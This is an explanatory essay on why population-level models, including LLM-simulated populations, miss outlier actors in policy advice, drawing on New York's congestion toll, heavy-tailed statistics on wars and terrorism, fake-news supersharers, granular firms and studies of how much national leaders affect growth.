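# Outlier actors and the limits of population-level models in AI policy advice

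## How population-level models produce policy advice, and what they assume about individuals

A population-level model predicts a social outcome from the typical behaviour of many people. Transport planners use such models to estimate how drivers will respond to a toll, and health officials use them to estimate how many people will accept a vaccine. The model may be a statistical model, a computer simulation or a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude. An AI system that advises on policy can draw on all three.

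Population-level models work when individual differences cancel out, which they often do. They fail when the outcome depends on an outlier actor, meaning a person or small group whose actions change the outcome more than the combined ordinary behaviour of the population does. A head of government, a central banker or the owner of a very large company can be an outlier actor.

### One toll, three kinds of model

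New York State passed a law in 2019 to charge drivers for entering the busiest part of Manhattan, a policy economists call congestion pricing. Since January 2025, drivers of most cars have paid $9 a day to drive south of 60th Street at peak hours.

A statistical trend model estimates a relationship from past data and applies it to the new case. If a higher price has cut car trips by a certain share before, it should cut them by a similar share again. The model contains only totals and averages, not individual drivers. The analyst Charles Komanoff maintains a spreadsheet that works at this aggregate level, and New York officials used an early version of it to draft the 2019 law. Tribeca Citizen's *ICYMI, Congestion pricing is back* reported that before the launch, Komanoff forecast a 15 to 16 percent rise in Manhattan travel speeds by 2031, nearly triple the expected initial gain.

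Statistics can also measure a policy's effect afterwards. In *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues used Google Maps traffic speeds and data from other cities to estimate how fast New York's traffic would have moved without a toll. The first version used Philadelphia, Boston, Chicago, Atlanta and Baltimore, according to NBER's *Impact of New York City's Congestion Pricing Program*. The difference between the estimate and the actual speeds is the toll's effect, an 11 percent increase in speed within the zone. That is about twice what Komanoff's forecast implied for the opening stage, though the two figures may not cover the same streets.

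An agent-based model simulates many separate agents that follow written rules and interact, so that the social outcome emerges from their behaviour. Liang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-based Simulation Evaluation of CBD Tolling*, tested a New York toll in MATSim, an open-source traffic simulator. Their model has a synthetic population of 8.24 million, with daily schedules copied from a household travel survey. Because of computing limits, they ran only 4 percent of it, about 320,000 agents.

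Each agent starts with a plan for the day that sets where it goes, when, and by what route and means of transport. The simulator runs all the plans at once on the city's roads and transit lines, scores each plan, changes some of them based on the scores, and runs the day again. A toll lowers the score of any plan that takes a car into the zone. The loop ends when no agent can raise its score by changing only its own plan, a state game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. With a $9 peak toll, car trips fell by 1.63 percent and public transport trips rose by 0.77 percent. The drop in car trips looks small partly because the figure covers all five boroughs, and many of those trips presumably go nowhere near the toll zone.

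An LLM-simulated population is a set of artificial respondents or agents whose answers and actions come from a large language model. *Can A Society of Generative Agents Simulate Human Behavior and Inform Public Health Policy?* (2025) applies a typical method to vaccine policy. The researchers gave 100 agents demographic profiles based on census data, linked them in a social network through which attitudes could spread, and tested different public health measures on them.

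Yan, Dai and Nie (2025), in *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making*, asked simulated residents of Chicago and Houston a question similar to New York's. They combined three levels each of transit fare, sales tax and driver fee into 27 packages. They prompted two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to vote on behalf of one community at a time, and included travel times and costs from a conventional traffic model in the prompt. In one version, each agent ranked up to five packages and an instant-runoff count picked the winner. The results broadly matched the packages that the conventional model rated best for travellers, except that the simulated voters were more averse to taxes. Yan and colleagues also ran a version that took the population-level approach in its simplest form, replacing the communities with a generic average resident of the city.

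Cook and colleagues measured a change in speed, Liang and colleagues a shift in travel habits, and Yan and colleagues a preference. An adviser might well want all three measurements, and researchers have begun to combine the methods. *GTA* (2026), for example, places LLM-driven personas in a city-scale traffic simulation so that planners can test fares and prices.

### What governments and campaigns use simulated people for

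LLM-simulated populations are the newest of these tools, and part of their appeal is their low cost. *MetaPersona* (2026) describes a way to build one of any size for under 50 cents a task. It also warns against treating the simulated answers as evidence about real individuals.

*Before It Goes Public* (GovTech Singapore, 2026) describes Echo, an app built by Singapore's government technology agency. A public officer pastes in a draft announcement, and AI personas based on transcripts of real focus groups react to it. The team tried it on a sample budget announcement of a $2 billion scheme to co-fund pay rises for lower-wage workers over three years. The small-business-owner persona objected to cost, regulation and staffing. A "critical intellectual" persona asked what would change structurally after the three years. Rewording the announcement will not settle that question, because it is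 about the policy itself. GovTech uses Echo to find weak spots in a draft and prepare better focus groups, not to predict public opinion, and describes the output as "hypotheses, not conclusions".

Political campaigns have a similar tool in the simulated focus group. Karpas (2026), in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, interviewed Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab, whose team has drawn up rules for when a party should use one. They accept its use for internal brainstorming, since a party can easily reverse the results, but consider it too risky for deciding whether to enter an alliance or for learning how voters make sense of politics. Novelli's reason is that language models reproduce average behaviour well and outliers badly, and in politics the outliers are often the people who influence everyone else. Porter (2026), in *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters*, tells campaign professionals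 that a simulated answer does not come from a voter, however plausible it sounds, and that its accuracy varies with the question and the group.

Researchers have also used LLMs to narrow down a long list of policies. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) starts from 31 possible measures against AI-driven political manipulation, which allow just over two billion combinations. The researchers used an algorithm to search for good combinations, weighing an LLM's ratings of how far each combination reduced the harm against experts' estimates of cost and the preferences of ordinary people. The ratings track perceived rather than actual harm. Barnett and colleagues offer the method as a way to decide what deserves closer study, and write that such simulations should "support, never replace" decision-makers.

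General guidance is more cautious still. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) lists four policymaking tasks that LLMs can support: collecting, interpreting and synthesising information, and drafting text. Forecasting how a population will respond is not among them. The paper also calls for a named person to answer for every decision to which a model contributes, and for policymakers to identify whom the model has under-represented.

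### Why averages are stable

All these tools depend on the idea of a distribution, which describes the values that occur in a population and how often each one occurs. For example, some residents of a city make no car trips in a week and some make twenty. The mean of the distribution is the average number of trips. Its spread is how far people typically lie from the mean, usually measured by the standard deviation, written σ. The tail is the far end of the distribution, where the rare extreme values lie.

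Nobody can predict one resident's trips with much confidence, but the average across many residents is easier to predict because individual deviations largely cancel. One person drives more than expected this week because of a sick parent, and another drives less because of a broken car. If people's trips are independent and each person's have standard deviation σ, the variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up, so the total for n people has variance nσ². Dividing the total by n to get the average divides the variance by n², which leaves σ²/n. The typical error of the average is the square root of that, σ/√n. If σ is 3 trips, the average of 100 people is typically off by 0.3 trips and the average of 10,000 people by 0.03.

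The result holds if people affect the outcome by roughly similar amounts, if they vary independently of one another, and if the model includes everyone who matters.

Independence fails easily. If people's deviations have a correlation of only 0.01, on a scale where 1 means that they move in lockstep, because they all read the same news or suffer the same weather, the error of the average stops shrinking at about a tenth of σ, however many people the planner adds. An average over a million such residents is no more accurate than an average over 100 independent ones.

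Averages can mislead when some actors are much larger than others. Suppose 10,000 drivers in a town each decide independently, with even odds, whether to drive into the centre on a given day. The expected number is 5,000 and the standard deviation is 50, so on about 95 days in 100 the count lies between 4,900 and 5,100. If a delivery firm also has 4,000 vans, and its owner decides each morning whether to send all of them or none, the count will be about 5,000 or about 9,000. If the owner's odds are also even, the mean is 7,000, which is far from either count. Having more drivers does not solve the problem. Even with a million, the standard deviation of their total is only 500, while the owner's decision changes the count by 4,000. Some quantities, such as wealth or deaths in war, have the same problem because their distributions are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are common enough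 for a few cases to make up much of the total.

Isaac Asimov based his *Foundation* stories on the same weakness. In them, the mathematician Hari Seldon invents "psychohistory", a science that makes probabilistic predictions about the future of a galactic civilisation, and uses it to plan for the fall of an empire. The plan goes wrong in "The Mule", a 1945 novella, when a mutant who can control other people's emotions conquers planet after planet. The Mule violates every condition because he has far more effect than anyone else, he pushes whole populations in the same direction, and Seldon's calculations did not include him.

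### Right about the drivers, wrong about the toll

New York had a milder version of the problem, and drivers there behaved much as expected. Tax Policy Center's *Congestion Pricing Revived in Manhattan, But Will Its Lower Price Work?* notes that every toll scenario in the official environmental assessment was projected to cut the number of vehicles entering the zone by at least 10 percent, the minimum under state law. After a year of tolls, the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the scheme, reported a drop of 11 percent, or about 73,000 vehicles a day. That is close to the forecast, although a much larger drop would also have satisfied "at least 10 percent".

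But anyone who used that forecast in May 2024 to predict Manhattan's traffic in July would have been wrong, because there was no toll in July. The MTA had planned to start charging on 30 June, at $15 for most cars. On 5 June Governor Kathy Hochul halted the plan, as Offenhartz and Marcelo (2024) reported for the Associated Press. Her order had no end date, and in a video message carried by CBS News, she cited the city's unfinished economic recovery as one reason for it. The MTA does not seem to have expected the order. It had scheduled a public webinar about the toll for that morning and canceled it fifteen minutes before the start, according to Newsday's *Once a staunch advocate, Gov. Hochul stuns with congestion pricing delay*. In November Hochul revived the toll at $9, to start on 5 January 2025, according to the MTA's announcement.

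The toll's survival still depends on a few people. In November 2026, a federal judge rejected the Trump administration's attempt to end the toll, according to Political Wire's *Judge Blocks Trump From Killing NYC Congestion Pricing* (2026). New York's transport agencies have also had to defend it before a federal appeals court, as Law360's *NY Urges 2nd Circ. To Stop DOT Push To End Congestion Pricing* reports.

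None of the traffic models included the decisions of a governor, a president or a judge. Their builders had asked only what drivers would do if the toll started, so the omission was not their error. An adviser would be wrong, however, to present the answer as a forecast of what was going to happen.

Researchers can include powerful individuals in a model if they know who those people are. *A Persona-based Rate Action Index* (2026) uses a separate LLM persona for each member of the Federal Open Market Committee, the small body that sets US interest rates. *Augur* (2026), a simulator of reactions to product and policy changes, gives each persona its own influence weight. Probably neither technique would have corrected the New York forecast. Governor Hochul had long supported the toll in public, so a persona built from her statements up to May 2024 would probably have let it go ahead.

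So advisers face this difficulty even when the model is good and they know who the powerful people are. They still have to decide what to recommend when the model may describe nearly everyone accurately but predict the wrong result.

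## Checking whether a few actors can dominate the outcome

Before building any model, an adviser can often find out whether one actor could outweigh the rest. In the town with 10,000 drivers and one delivery firm, a list of vehicle owners would have been enough, because it would have shown that one owner has 4,000 vans. Most lists are less complete, and the adviser usually has to judge how large the next case could be from a record of past cases, such as wars, attacks or company accounts.

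### What a heavy tail does to an average

The usual model for such records is the Pareto tail, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who noticed that 20 percent of the population owned 80 percent of the land in Italy. Above some minimum size L, the probability that a case is larger than x is

P(X > x) = (L/x)^α

where X is the size of a randomly chosen case and α is the tail index. Doubling x divides the probability by 2^α, which is 8 if α is 3 but only 2 if α is 1. The lower the index, the more slowly large cases become rare. Statisticians also call this pattern a power law. Many papers quote the exponent of the probability density instead, which is α + 1, so a published exponent of 2.4 means a tail index of 1.4.

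*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) illustrates the pattern with an imaginary America where heights follow a power law but still average 1.7 metres. Nearly 60,000 people would be as tall as the tallest man on record, one would be as tall as the Empire State Building, and 180 million would be 17 centimetres tall. Anyone measuring these people in random order would find long runs of tiny people before reaching someone tall enough to change the average noticeably.

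The mean is the integral, from L upward, of each size x times its density, αL^α/x^(α+1). It equals αL/(α − 1) if α is above 1. If α is 1 or less, the largest sizes contribute so much that the integral grows without limit, and the mean is infinite. The variance depends on squared sizes, which grow faster, so it is infinite whenever α is 2 or less.

Any real set of cases has a finite average, but if the underlying mean is infinite, that average never settles, because sooner or later a case arrives that is large enough to move it. If only the variance is infinite, the average does settle, but slowly. The usual error formula, σ/√n, doesn't apply because σ is infinite. For α between 1 and 2, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n^(1−1/α) instead of 1/√n. At α = 1.5, this means the error shrinks with the cube root of n, so making the average ten times more accurate takes 1,000 times as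 many cases instead of 100.

The same model gives the share of the total that the largest cases hold. Let p be the fraction of cases that count as the top, such as 0.01. The cutoff h is the size that a fraction p of cases exceed, so (L/h)^α = p and h = L·p^(−1/α). Integrating as before, but from h upward, gives αL^α·h^(1−α)/(α − 1). Dividing that by the mean leaves (h/L)^(1−α), and putting in the value of h gives

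share of the top fraction p = p^(1−1/α)

The top 1 percent's share is about 5 percent at α = 3, 22 percent at α = 1.5 and 53 percent at α = 1.16. The last index corresponds to Pareto's 80/20 rule. *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions* (Taleb and Douady, 2014) shows this by applying the rule repeatedly to its own top group. The formula requires α above 1 because the total is not finite otherwise.

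### Three tests on past cases

The quickest test is to divide the largest case by the total. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) analyses 24 data sets and gives the number of cases, the mean and the maximum for each. The shares below follow from those figures.

| Quantity | Cases | Largest case as share of total | Tail index |
|---|---|---|---|
| War deaths per 10,000 people in the warring nations, 1816–1980 | 115 | 21% | 0.7 ± 0.2 |
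| Customers affected by US blackouts, 1984–2002 | 211 | 14% | 1.3 ± 0.3 |
| Deaths in terrorist attacks, 1968–2006 | 9,101 | 7% | 1.4 ± 0.2 |
| Population of US cities, towns and villages, 2000 | 19,447 | 5% | 1.37 ± 0.08 |
| Papers per mathematician | 401,445 | 0.05% | 3.3 ± 0.1 |

A short list raises the largest share, since even 115 equal wars would each account for 0.9 percent of the deaths. The terrorism figure is more striking because one attack out of so many, the attack on New York on 11 September 2001, accounts for 7 percent of all the deaths. No other attack in the data killed more than about 500 people, so without that day the largest share would have been under 1.5 percent.

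The share of the top 1 percent has the same weakness. Taleb and Douady simulated a Pareto distribution with α = 1.1, where the top 1 percent hold 66 percent of the total. In samples of 1,000 cases the measured share averaged 41 percent, and even with 100 million cases it reached only 61 percent. A sample usually misses the largest cases, so the measured share is nearly always too low. Taleb and Douady therefore recommend estimating the tail index first and calculating the share from it.

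In another test, the adviser divides the largest case so far by the running total after each new case. If the mean is finite, this ratio falls towards zero; if it keeps jumping back up, the mean may be infinite. Repeating the test with squared sizes checks whether the variance is finite. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, applied the test to 565 conflicts since AD 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people. When they scaled deaths to today's world population, the ratio did not settle towards zero even without squaring.

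The most informative test is a fitted tail index with its error. For n cases above the minimum L, the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value of α that makes the observed data most probable, is

α = n / Σ ln(xᵢ/L)

and its standard error is about α/√n. With 100 cases, an index of 1.4 has an error of 0.14. Few quantities follow a power law over their whole range, so L also needs choosing. Clauset and colleagues try each possible minimum and keep the one at which the fitted curve lies closest to the data. They advise caution with fewer than about 50 cases.

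The error in the estimate of α also matters, because uncertainty about the index raises the expected concentration. If α is equally likely to be 1.2 or 1.8, the top 1 percent hold either 46 or 13 percent of the total, which averages to 30 percent. Using the average α of 1.5 would give only 22 percent.

A sensible test of whether a tail is too heavy for a population-level model is to remove the largest case, or add one twice as large, and see whether the advice changes. There is no universal threshold for how heavy a tail can be before such a model fails this test.

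### How the check goes wrong

Many researchers have estimated the index by plotting the logarithm of frequency against the logarithm of size and fitting a straight line to the points. A power law gives a straight line on such a plot, but other distributions can look roughly straight too. *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* fits a line to simulated data that do not follow a power law and gets an R² of 0.96, where 1 is a perfect fit.

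The estimated slope can also be badly wrong. Clauset and colleagues generated 10,000 values with a true tail index of 1.5. Fitting a line to an ordinary histogram gave 0.39, with a stated error of only 0.05, while maximum likelihood gave 1.50. An adviser who relied on the line would have wrongly concluded that the mean was infinite. *Tunable robustness in power-law inference* (2023) finds that routine errors in the data can bias maximum likelihood too, but that grouping the values into logarithmic bins first largely removes the bias.

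A good fit rarely proves that the tail is a power law. Of the 24 data sets, 17 were consistent with one, but Clauset and colleagues could rule out the alternatives only for word frequencies in *Moby Dick*. Wars and terrorist attacks fit a log-normal distribution about as well as a power law. A log-normal also has a heavy tail, but it eventually falls off faster. The difference hardly matters for deciding whether a few cases dominate the record, but it matters a great deal for estimating the chance of an event larger than any on record.

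Short records cause a different error. Only five large interstate wars, with at least 26,625 battle deaths each, began between 1940 and 2003, against ten between 1914 and 1939, but this drop could be luck. When Clauset simulated histories in which the risk of war never changed, 62 percent contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful. The peace would have to last about another century before anyone could distinguish it from luck. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) gives a simpler example. In 1864, a forecaster relying on past data would have expected no US president to be assassinated in the next 40 years, but three were.

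Upper bounds are easy to miss because the data seldom come near them. Cirillo and Taleb estimated a tail index of about 0.67 for war deaths, which implies an infinite mean, but the true mean must be finite because no war can kill more people than are alive. They rescaled the death tolls so that those of ordinary wars barely change while the bound, 7.2 billion deaths, becomes infinite. They then fitted the tail to the rescaled data and converted the result back. For conflicts with more than 145,000 deaths, scaled to the 2015 population, the estimated mean was 37 million, so the average in the historical record, about half that, is far too low.

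The result also depends on what counts as one case. Historians group a long series of campaigns as the "Mongol invasions", which makes one enormous event out of what may have been dozens. Cirillo and Taleb considered cutting every conflict at 25 years but rejected the idea as arbitrary. They were less worried about inaccurate death tolls, although estimates for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China range from 8 to 36 million. Varying such figures between their extremes barely changed the index.

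### False news, wars and terrorist attacks

The sharing of false news on social media is among the most concentrated behaviors that researchers have measured. Grinberg and colleagues (2019) studied 16,442 American voters on Twitter during the 2016 election and found that 0.1 percent of them, about 16 people, shared nearly 80 percent of the links to false news sites. That group is too small to support many conclusions about its members' characteristics.

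Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024), in *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*, repeated the exercise for the 2020 election with 664,391 voters. This time 2,107 people, or 0.3 percent, accounted for 80 percent of the false news. Other political news was also concentrated, with 11,199 people, or 1.7 percent, accounting for 80 percent of it, but false news was several times more so. Of the voters on Twitter, 5.2 percent followed at least one of the 2,107, who supplied about a quarter of the false news available to an average follower. Twitter has changed a good deal since 2020, and the study measured sharing and exposure, not whether the sharing changed anyone's beliefs or votes.

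War deaths have an even heavier tail. The median interstate war since 1823 killed 7,900 people in battle, while the Second World War killed 16.6 million. That is more than four times the total for the 38 interstate wars since 1946, which killed about 3.5 million people in battle, an average of 93,334 per war. Clauset estimates a tail index of 0.53 ± 0.07 from the 51 largest of 95 wars between 1823 and 2003. Cirillo and Taleb's estimate, which covers many more centuries and includes civilian deaths, is also below 1, at 0.67.

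Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, explain how wars get that large. They divided each year's deaths by the previous year's and found that a war was about as likely to become ten times deadlier as ten times less deadly. A war's size therefore depends on repeated multiplication, and a few large increases in a row produce an enormous death toll. Differences between individuals can compound in the same way when their effects multiply, instead of cancelling out as they do when effects add. Very large civil wars tend to de-escalate, which helps explain why their size distribution has a lighter tail than that of wars between states. An adviser without data can still ask whether effects add or multiply. In epidemics, for instance, they multiply because one person can infect many others.

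Terrorism lies between wars and ordinary crowd behaviour. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2013) puts the tail index at 1.4 ± 0.1, based on 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007. More recent figures fit the pattern. According to Vision of Humanity's *2024 Global Terrorism Index Briefing* (2024), terrorism killed 8,352 people in 3,350 incidents in 2023. ASIS International's *Terrorism Trends Fueled by Sahel Conflicts, Western Lone Actor Attacks* counts 1,195 deaths in the Hamas attacks of 7 October, which is 14 percent of the year's total.

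But a large event does not always have a small group behind it. The 2,107 supersharers are people, so their share of the total directly measures how concentrated activity is among individuals. The Second World War was a single event in which tens of millions took part. Its size shows that one case can dominate the record, but the adviser still has to find out whether a few people's decisions made it so large. *Patterns in Conflict Dynamics in Yemen and Syria* (2026) suggests that the heavy tail in deaths per event may instead come from the way fighting groups merge and break apart.

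### Large firms and the whole economy

For firms, economists can calculate how much the largest ones move the total. Gabaix (2011), in *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, starts from an economy in which each firm's output rises or falls at random. The growth of the total is the sum of each firm's growth multiplied by its share of output. If the firms vary independently and each has volatility σ (the standard deviation of its yearly growth), the variances add up, and the volatility of the whole economy is

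σ × √(sum of the squared shares)

Gabaix estimates σ, the volatility of a single firm's growth, at 12 percent a year, based on the 100 largest US firms. In an economy of a million equal firms, each share is one millionth, so the square root of the sum of squared shares is one thousandth, and the economy's volatility is 0.012 percent. That is far too small to matter, since actual output fluctuates by around 1 percent or more. But one firm with a 20 percent share contributes 0.2 × 12 = 2.4 percent by itself, no matter how many small firms there are.

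Real firm sizes are close to the second case, with a tail index of 1.059 ± 0.054 in US census data. With an index of 1, a million firms produce a volatility of about 1.4 percent, over a hundred times that of a million equally sized firms. Gabaix calls this the granular hypothesis, because the economy consists partly of large "grains", firms whose fluctuations do not average out. In 2000, Nokia alone contributed 1.6 percentage points of Finland's economic growth.

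The argument holds only if large firms are nearly as volatile as small ones. If Walmart were a collection of independent supermarkets, the ups and downs of individual stores would mostly cancel out. Gabaix replies that a new supermarket shares the fortunes of the whole company, and that volatility falls only slightly as firms grow.

A more serious objection is that the economy may be driving the growth of large firms, rather than the reverse. Gabaix therefore subtracts the average growth of large firms from each firm's growth, leaving the part specific to that firm. Weighted by size, these firm-specific parts for the top 100 firms account for about a third of the year-to-year variation in US growth. The method fails if the largest firms respond more strongly to common shocks than the average large firm does, and Gabaix calls the evidence tentative. French data support his finding, however.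 In *Firms, Destinations and Aggregate Fluctuations*, Di Giovanni, Levchenko and Mejean used data on all French firms from 1990 to 2007 and found that firm-specific changes mattered about as much for total sales as changes common to a sector or the country.

The formula works for any total made up of individual shares, such as campaign donations, exports or a city's water use. One divided by the sum of the squared shares gives the number of equal, independent actors that would produce the same volatility. If one actor has a 20 percent share, that number cannot exceed 25, even if there are millions of actors.

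### Where the check comes out negative

In many areas, no individual can get far enough from the average to matter. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman give the example of human height, where even the tallest and shortest adults are within about a factor of two of the mean. Car speeds on a highway also stay fairly close to their average. A planner who sets door heights or speed limits can safely use a population-level model.

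A few very productive people do not always dominate the total. The most prolific mathematician in one dataset wrote 1,416 papers, nearly 200 times the average, but only one in every 2,000 papers in the data. Rules can also limit one person's share of a total, as biology can. An election gives each voter one vote, so no voter can dominate the count, although a donor or a supersharer might influence many voters.

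Car trips also pass this check, since nobody can make enough of them to change Manhattan's traffic. But Governor Hochul's power to halt the toll came from her office, so it wouldn't appear in any record of car trips. An adviser who has checked the distribution should therefore also list the people who could stop, delay or change the policy through legal power, ownership or control of something everyone else needs. Making this list requires no statistics and takes an afternoon with the relevant statute and an organisation chart.

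### Whether AI makes past data a poor guide

A tail index is calculated from past data, and in the past most large undertakings needed many people. The 2,107 supersharers seem to have worked mostly by hand. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues estimate that at most 7 percent of them were bots, and three-quarters of an average supersharer's posts were retweets. Time limited how much each could share. AI may relax that limit, and it could do the same for fraud, hacking or running a company.

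AI's effect on the tail depends on whether it makes existing actors more effective or enables more people to act. If it makes everyone twice as effective, every case doubles in size, but the top 1 percent of cases keep the same share of the total. If it enables more people to act, the number of cases rises, and the size of the typical largest case grows in proportion to n^(1/α), where n is the number of cases and α is the tail index. With terrorism's index of 1.4, ten times as many attacks would typically make the largest about five times as deadly.

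The index itself falls only if AI helps the most capable actors more than the rest. Suppose AI turns a case of size X, measured in multiples of L, into one of size X^k. The index then changes from α to α/k. With k = 1.2, an index of 1.4 drops to 1.17, and the top 1 percent's share rises from 27 to 52 percent. If AI mainly helps beginners, k is below 1 and the tail gets lighter, though there may be many more cases.

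AI companies' reports contain some evidence that small groups can now do more. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report: August 2025* describes a criminal who used the company's coding tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. Anthropic judged that this would previously have required a team. In November 2025 the company reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used the same tool against about 30 targets, with AI doing 80 to 90 percent of the work. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and the model's output sometimes included made-up findings.

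These cases show that AI can replace labour in an attack, but not that the largest attacks have become larger. Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects. An adviser would need the sizes of many attacks, with and without AI, to estimate a change in the index.

Clauset and Woodard found that the power-law pattern in terrorism persisted for 40 years, through the spread of suicide attacks and the end of many terrorist organisations, although the index varied somewhat. This is some reassurance, but it is unclear whether AI is a change of the same kind, since suicide attacks still needed recruiters and bomb-makers. Clauset and Woodard also doubt that the process will stay stable in the long term, and name technology as one reason.

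Past data will probably not show soon how AI affects the tail. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman's estimate of the tail exponent for terrorism has an error of 0.2, so a fall from 1.4 to 1.2 could go unnoticed for years, even though it would raise the top 1 percent's share from 27 to 46 percent. An adviser can run the check at both values. If the recommendation is the same, the adviser does not need to determine AI's effect on the tail first.

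## Finding out whether individuals caused the change

Governor Hochul's effect on the New York toll is easy to establish, because the toll was about to start and her order stopped it. Most claims about the influence of powerful people are harder to check. The US economy grew by more than 6 percent a year in Harry Truman's second term, faster than under any other postwar president. Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, use this example to ask how much credit a leader deserves, since Truman may have just been in office at a good time.

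Comparing growth under different leaders does not show whether the leaders caused the difference, because growth also affects who leads. Coups are more common when growth is low, and US presidents are more likely to lose an election during a recession. New leaders therefore tend to take office in bad times, and if the economy then recovers by itself, they get the credit. Easterly and Pennings (2020) find in *Leader Value Added* that when a country's growth is one percentage point lower, the chance that its leader changes that year is half a percentage point higher.

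### Deaths in office

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents. The timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy.

Jones and Olken's data cover 1,108 national leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, of whom 105 died in office. They excluded the 28 who were assassinated, because an assassination may be a response to conditions in the country. Another 65 died of natural causes and 12 in accidents, including an Australian prime minister who drowned while skin-diving. Growth data existed for 62 of these 77 deaths, but five came too soon after another leader's death in the same country, which left 57.

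Jones and Olken compared average growth in income per person in the five years before each death with growth in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. Some of the changes were large. China's economy grew 1.7 percent a year under Mao and 5.9 percent a year after he died in 1976. Mozambique's shrank 7.7 percent a year under Samora Machel and grew 2.4 percent a year after he died in a plane crash in 1986.

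Either change could still be a coincidence, because growth is volatile. If yearly growth has standard deviation σ, the difference between two T-year averages has variance 2σ²/T. In these countries σ is about 6 percentage points, so with T = 5 the difference has a standard deviation of about 3.8 points even if leaders have no effect.

If leaders do matter, each death also replaces one leader's effect with another's. Let θ be the extra growth from a leader who is one standard deviation better than average. If successive leaders are unrelated, the swap adds 2θ² to the variance, so the ratio of the actual variance to the variance expected by chance is

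J = 1 + Tθ²/σ²

Jones and Olken measured a J of 1.31, so growth varied 31 percent more across these deaths than it normally would. Solving for θ gives about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year. This large effect surprised them. Jones told Kellogg Insight's *Do Leaders Matter?* (2007) that they had expected effects only on "a subtler set of policies".

If leaders had no effect, a J this high would occur about 6 percent of the time. In a second test, which ranks each change against the changes in the same country in other years, the chance is under 2 percent. Jones and Olken also repeated the tests with the dates of the deaths moved back by five or six years. They found nothing unusual around these false dates, as expected if the deaths caused the changes.

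Berry and Fowler raise the concern that the disruption of a sudden death might affect growth even if the old and new leaders were equally good. Jones and Olken had tried to deal with this by skipping the first year or two after each death. With two years skipped, the ranking test no longer shows a clear effect for leaders as a whole, since a result at least that strong would occur 17 percent of the time if leaders had no effect. It still shows one for autocrats, for whom the figure is 5 percent.

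### Why the effect appears under autocrats

Jones and Olken divided the leaders using Polity IV, a dataset that scores countries' political institutions from autocratic to democratic. For the 29 autocrats, J was 1.62, which implies that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds 2.1 percentage points to yearly growth. For the 22 democratic leaders, J was 1.00, the value expected by chance.

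The contrast also appears among the autocrats. Growth changed sharply after the deaths of the nine who ruled without political parties, but not detectably after the deaths of the 15 who ruled with them. The groups are small, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, it fits the sociologist Max Weber's theory that leaders have substantial influence only when other institutions are weak, as Jones (2008) summarises it in *National Leadership and Economic Growth*.

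However, weak institutions do not always empower a leader. The 15 deaths in the poorest countries had no detectable effect on growth. Jones and Olken suggest that even an autocrat may lack the means to change much in a failing state. A leader who can affect one outcome may also be unable to affect others. Inflation changed after autocrats died, but the study found no persuasive evidence of changes in government spending, trade or armed conflict. Because wars are rare, a sample of 57 deaths might be too small to detect an effect on conflict.

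The result for democracies has two possible explanations. Parliaments, courts and parties may prevent leaders from doing much good or harm, or elections may select similar leaders. Tests of this kind cannot distinguish between these explanations, because they detect only differences between leaders. If a leader dies and the successor makes the same decisions the leader would have made, the death does not change growth, however powerful the office is.

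Jones and Olken's second study, *Hit or Miss?* (2009), relies on a different accident, whether an assassin succeeds. They compared attempts that killed the leader with attempts the leader survived, because countries where someone tries to kill the leader are probably unusual and comparing them with peaceful countries would mislead. They counted only attempts in which the attacker discharged a weapon, since survival after that point is largely a matter of luck.

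When an autocrat died, the country moved to democracy at three times the background rate, according to Jones. Assassinations in democracies did not change the political system. The finding about autocrats means that one person's survival can affect a country's institutions as well as its growth. It does not mean that killing an autocrat usually brings democracy, because three times a low rate can still be low.

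### Shuffling the leaders

Deaths in office are rare, and an adviser may not be able to find out how less prominent leaders died. Berry and Fowler developed a test that needs no information about leaders except when each one served. They calculate average growth under each leader and the share of all the variation in growth that these averages account for. Then they shuffle the order of the leaders within each country, keeping each one's years in office together, and calculate the share again. They do this a thousand times and count how often a shuffled order accounts for at least as much of the variation as the real one.

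Suppose a country grows by 4, 4 and 1 percent over three years, and one leader governs for the first two years and another for the third. The leaders' averages are 4 and 1, which account for all the variation in growth. If the shuffle puts the second leader first, that leader's average becomes 4 and the other's becomes 2.5, which account for only a quarter of the variation. One country proves nothing, but if the real order fits better than the shuffled ones across many countries, growth is changing when leaders change.

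The comparison with shuffled leaders matters because the raw share can be very misleading. In large US cities, mayors' personal averages account for 61 percent of the variation in employment growth, but averages for mayors in a random order also account for 61 percent. Local trends last for years, so almost any way of dividing the timeline will seem to explain much of the variation.

For world leaders between 1876 and 2010, the real order accounts for 27.5 percent of the variation in growth, and the shuffled orders account for 24.4 percent on average. Only three of the thousand shuffles account for more than the real order does. To turn that gap into an effect size, Berry and Fowler ran the test on simulated data in which they had set the leaders' effect themselves. They conclude that differences between leaders account for about 24 percent of the variation in growth within countries. A leader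 one standard deviation above average adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, almost exactly Jones and Olken's figure.

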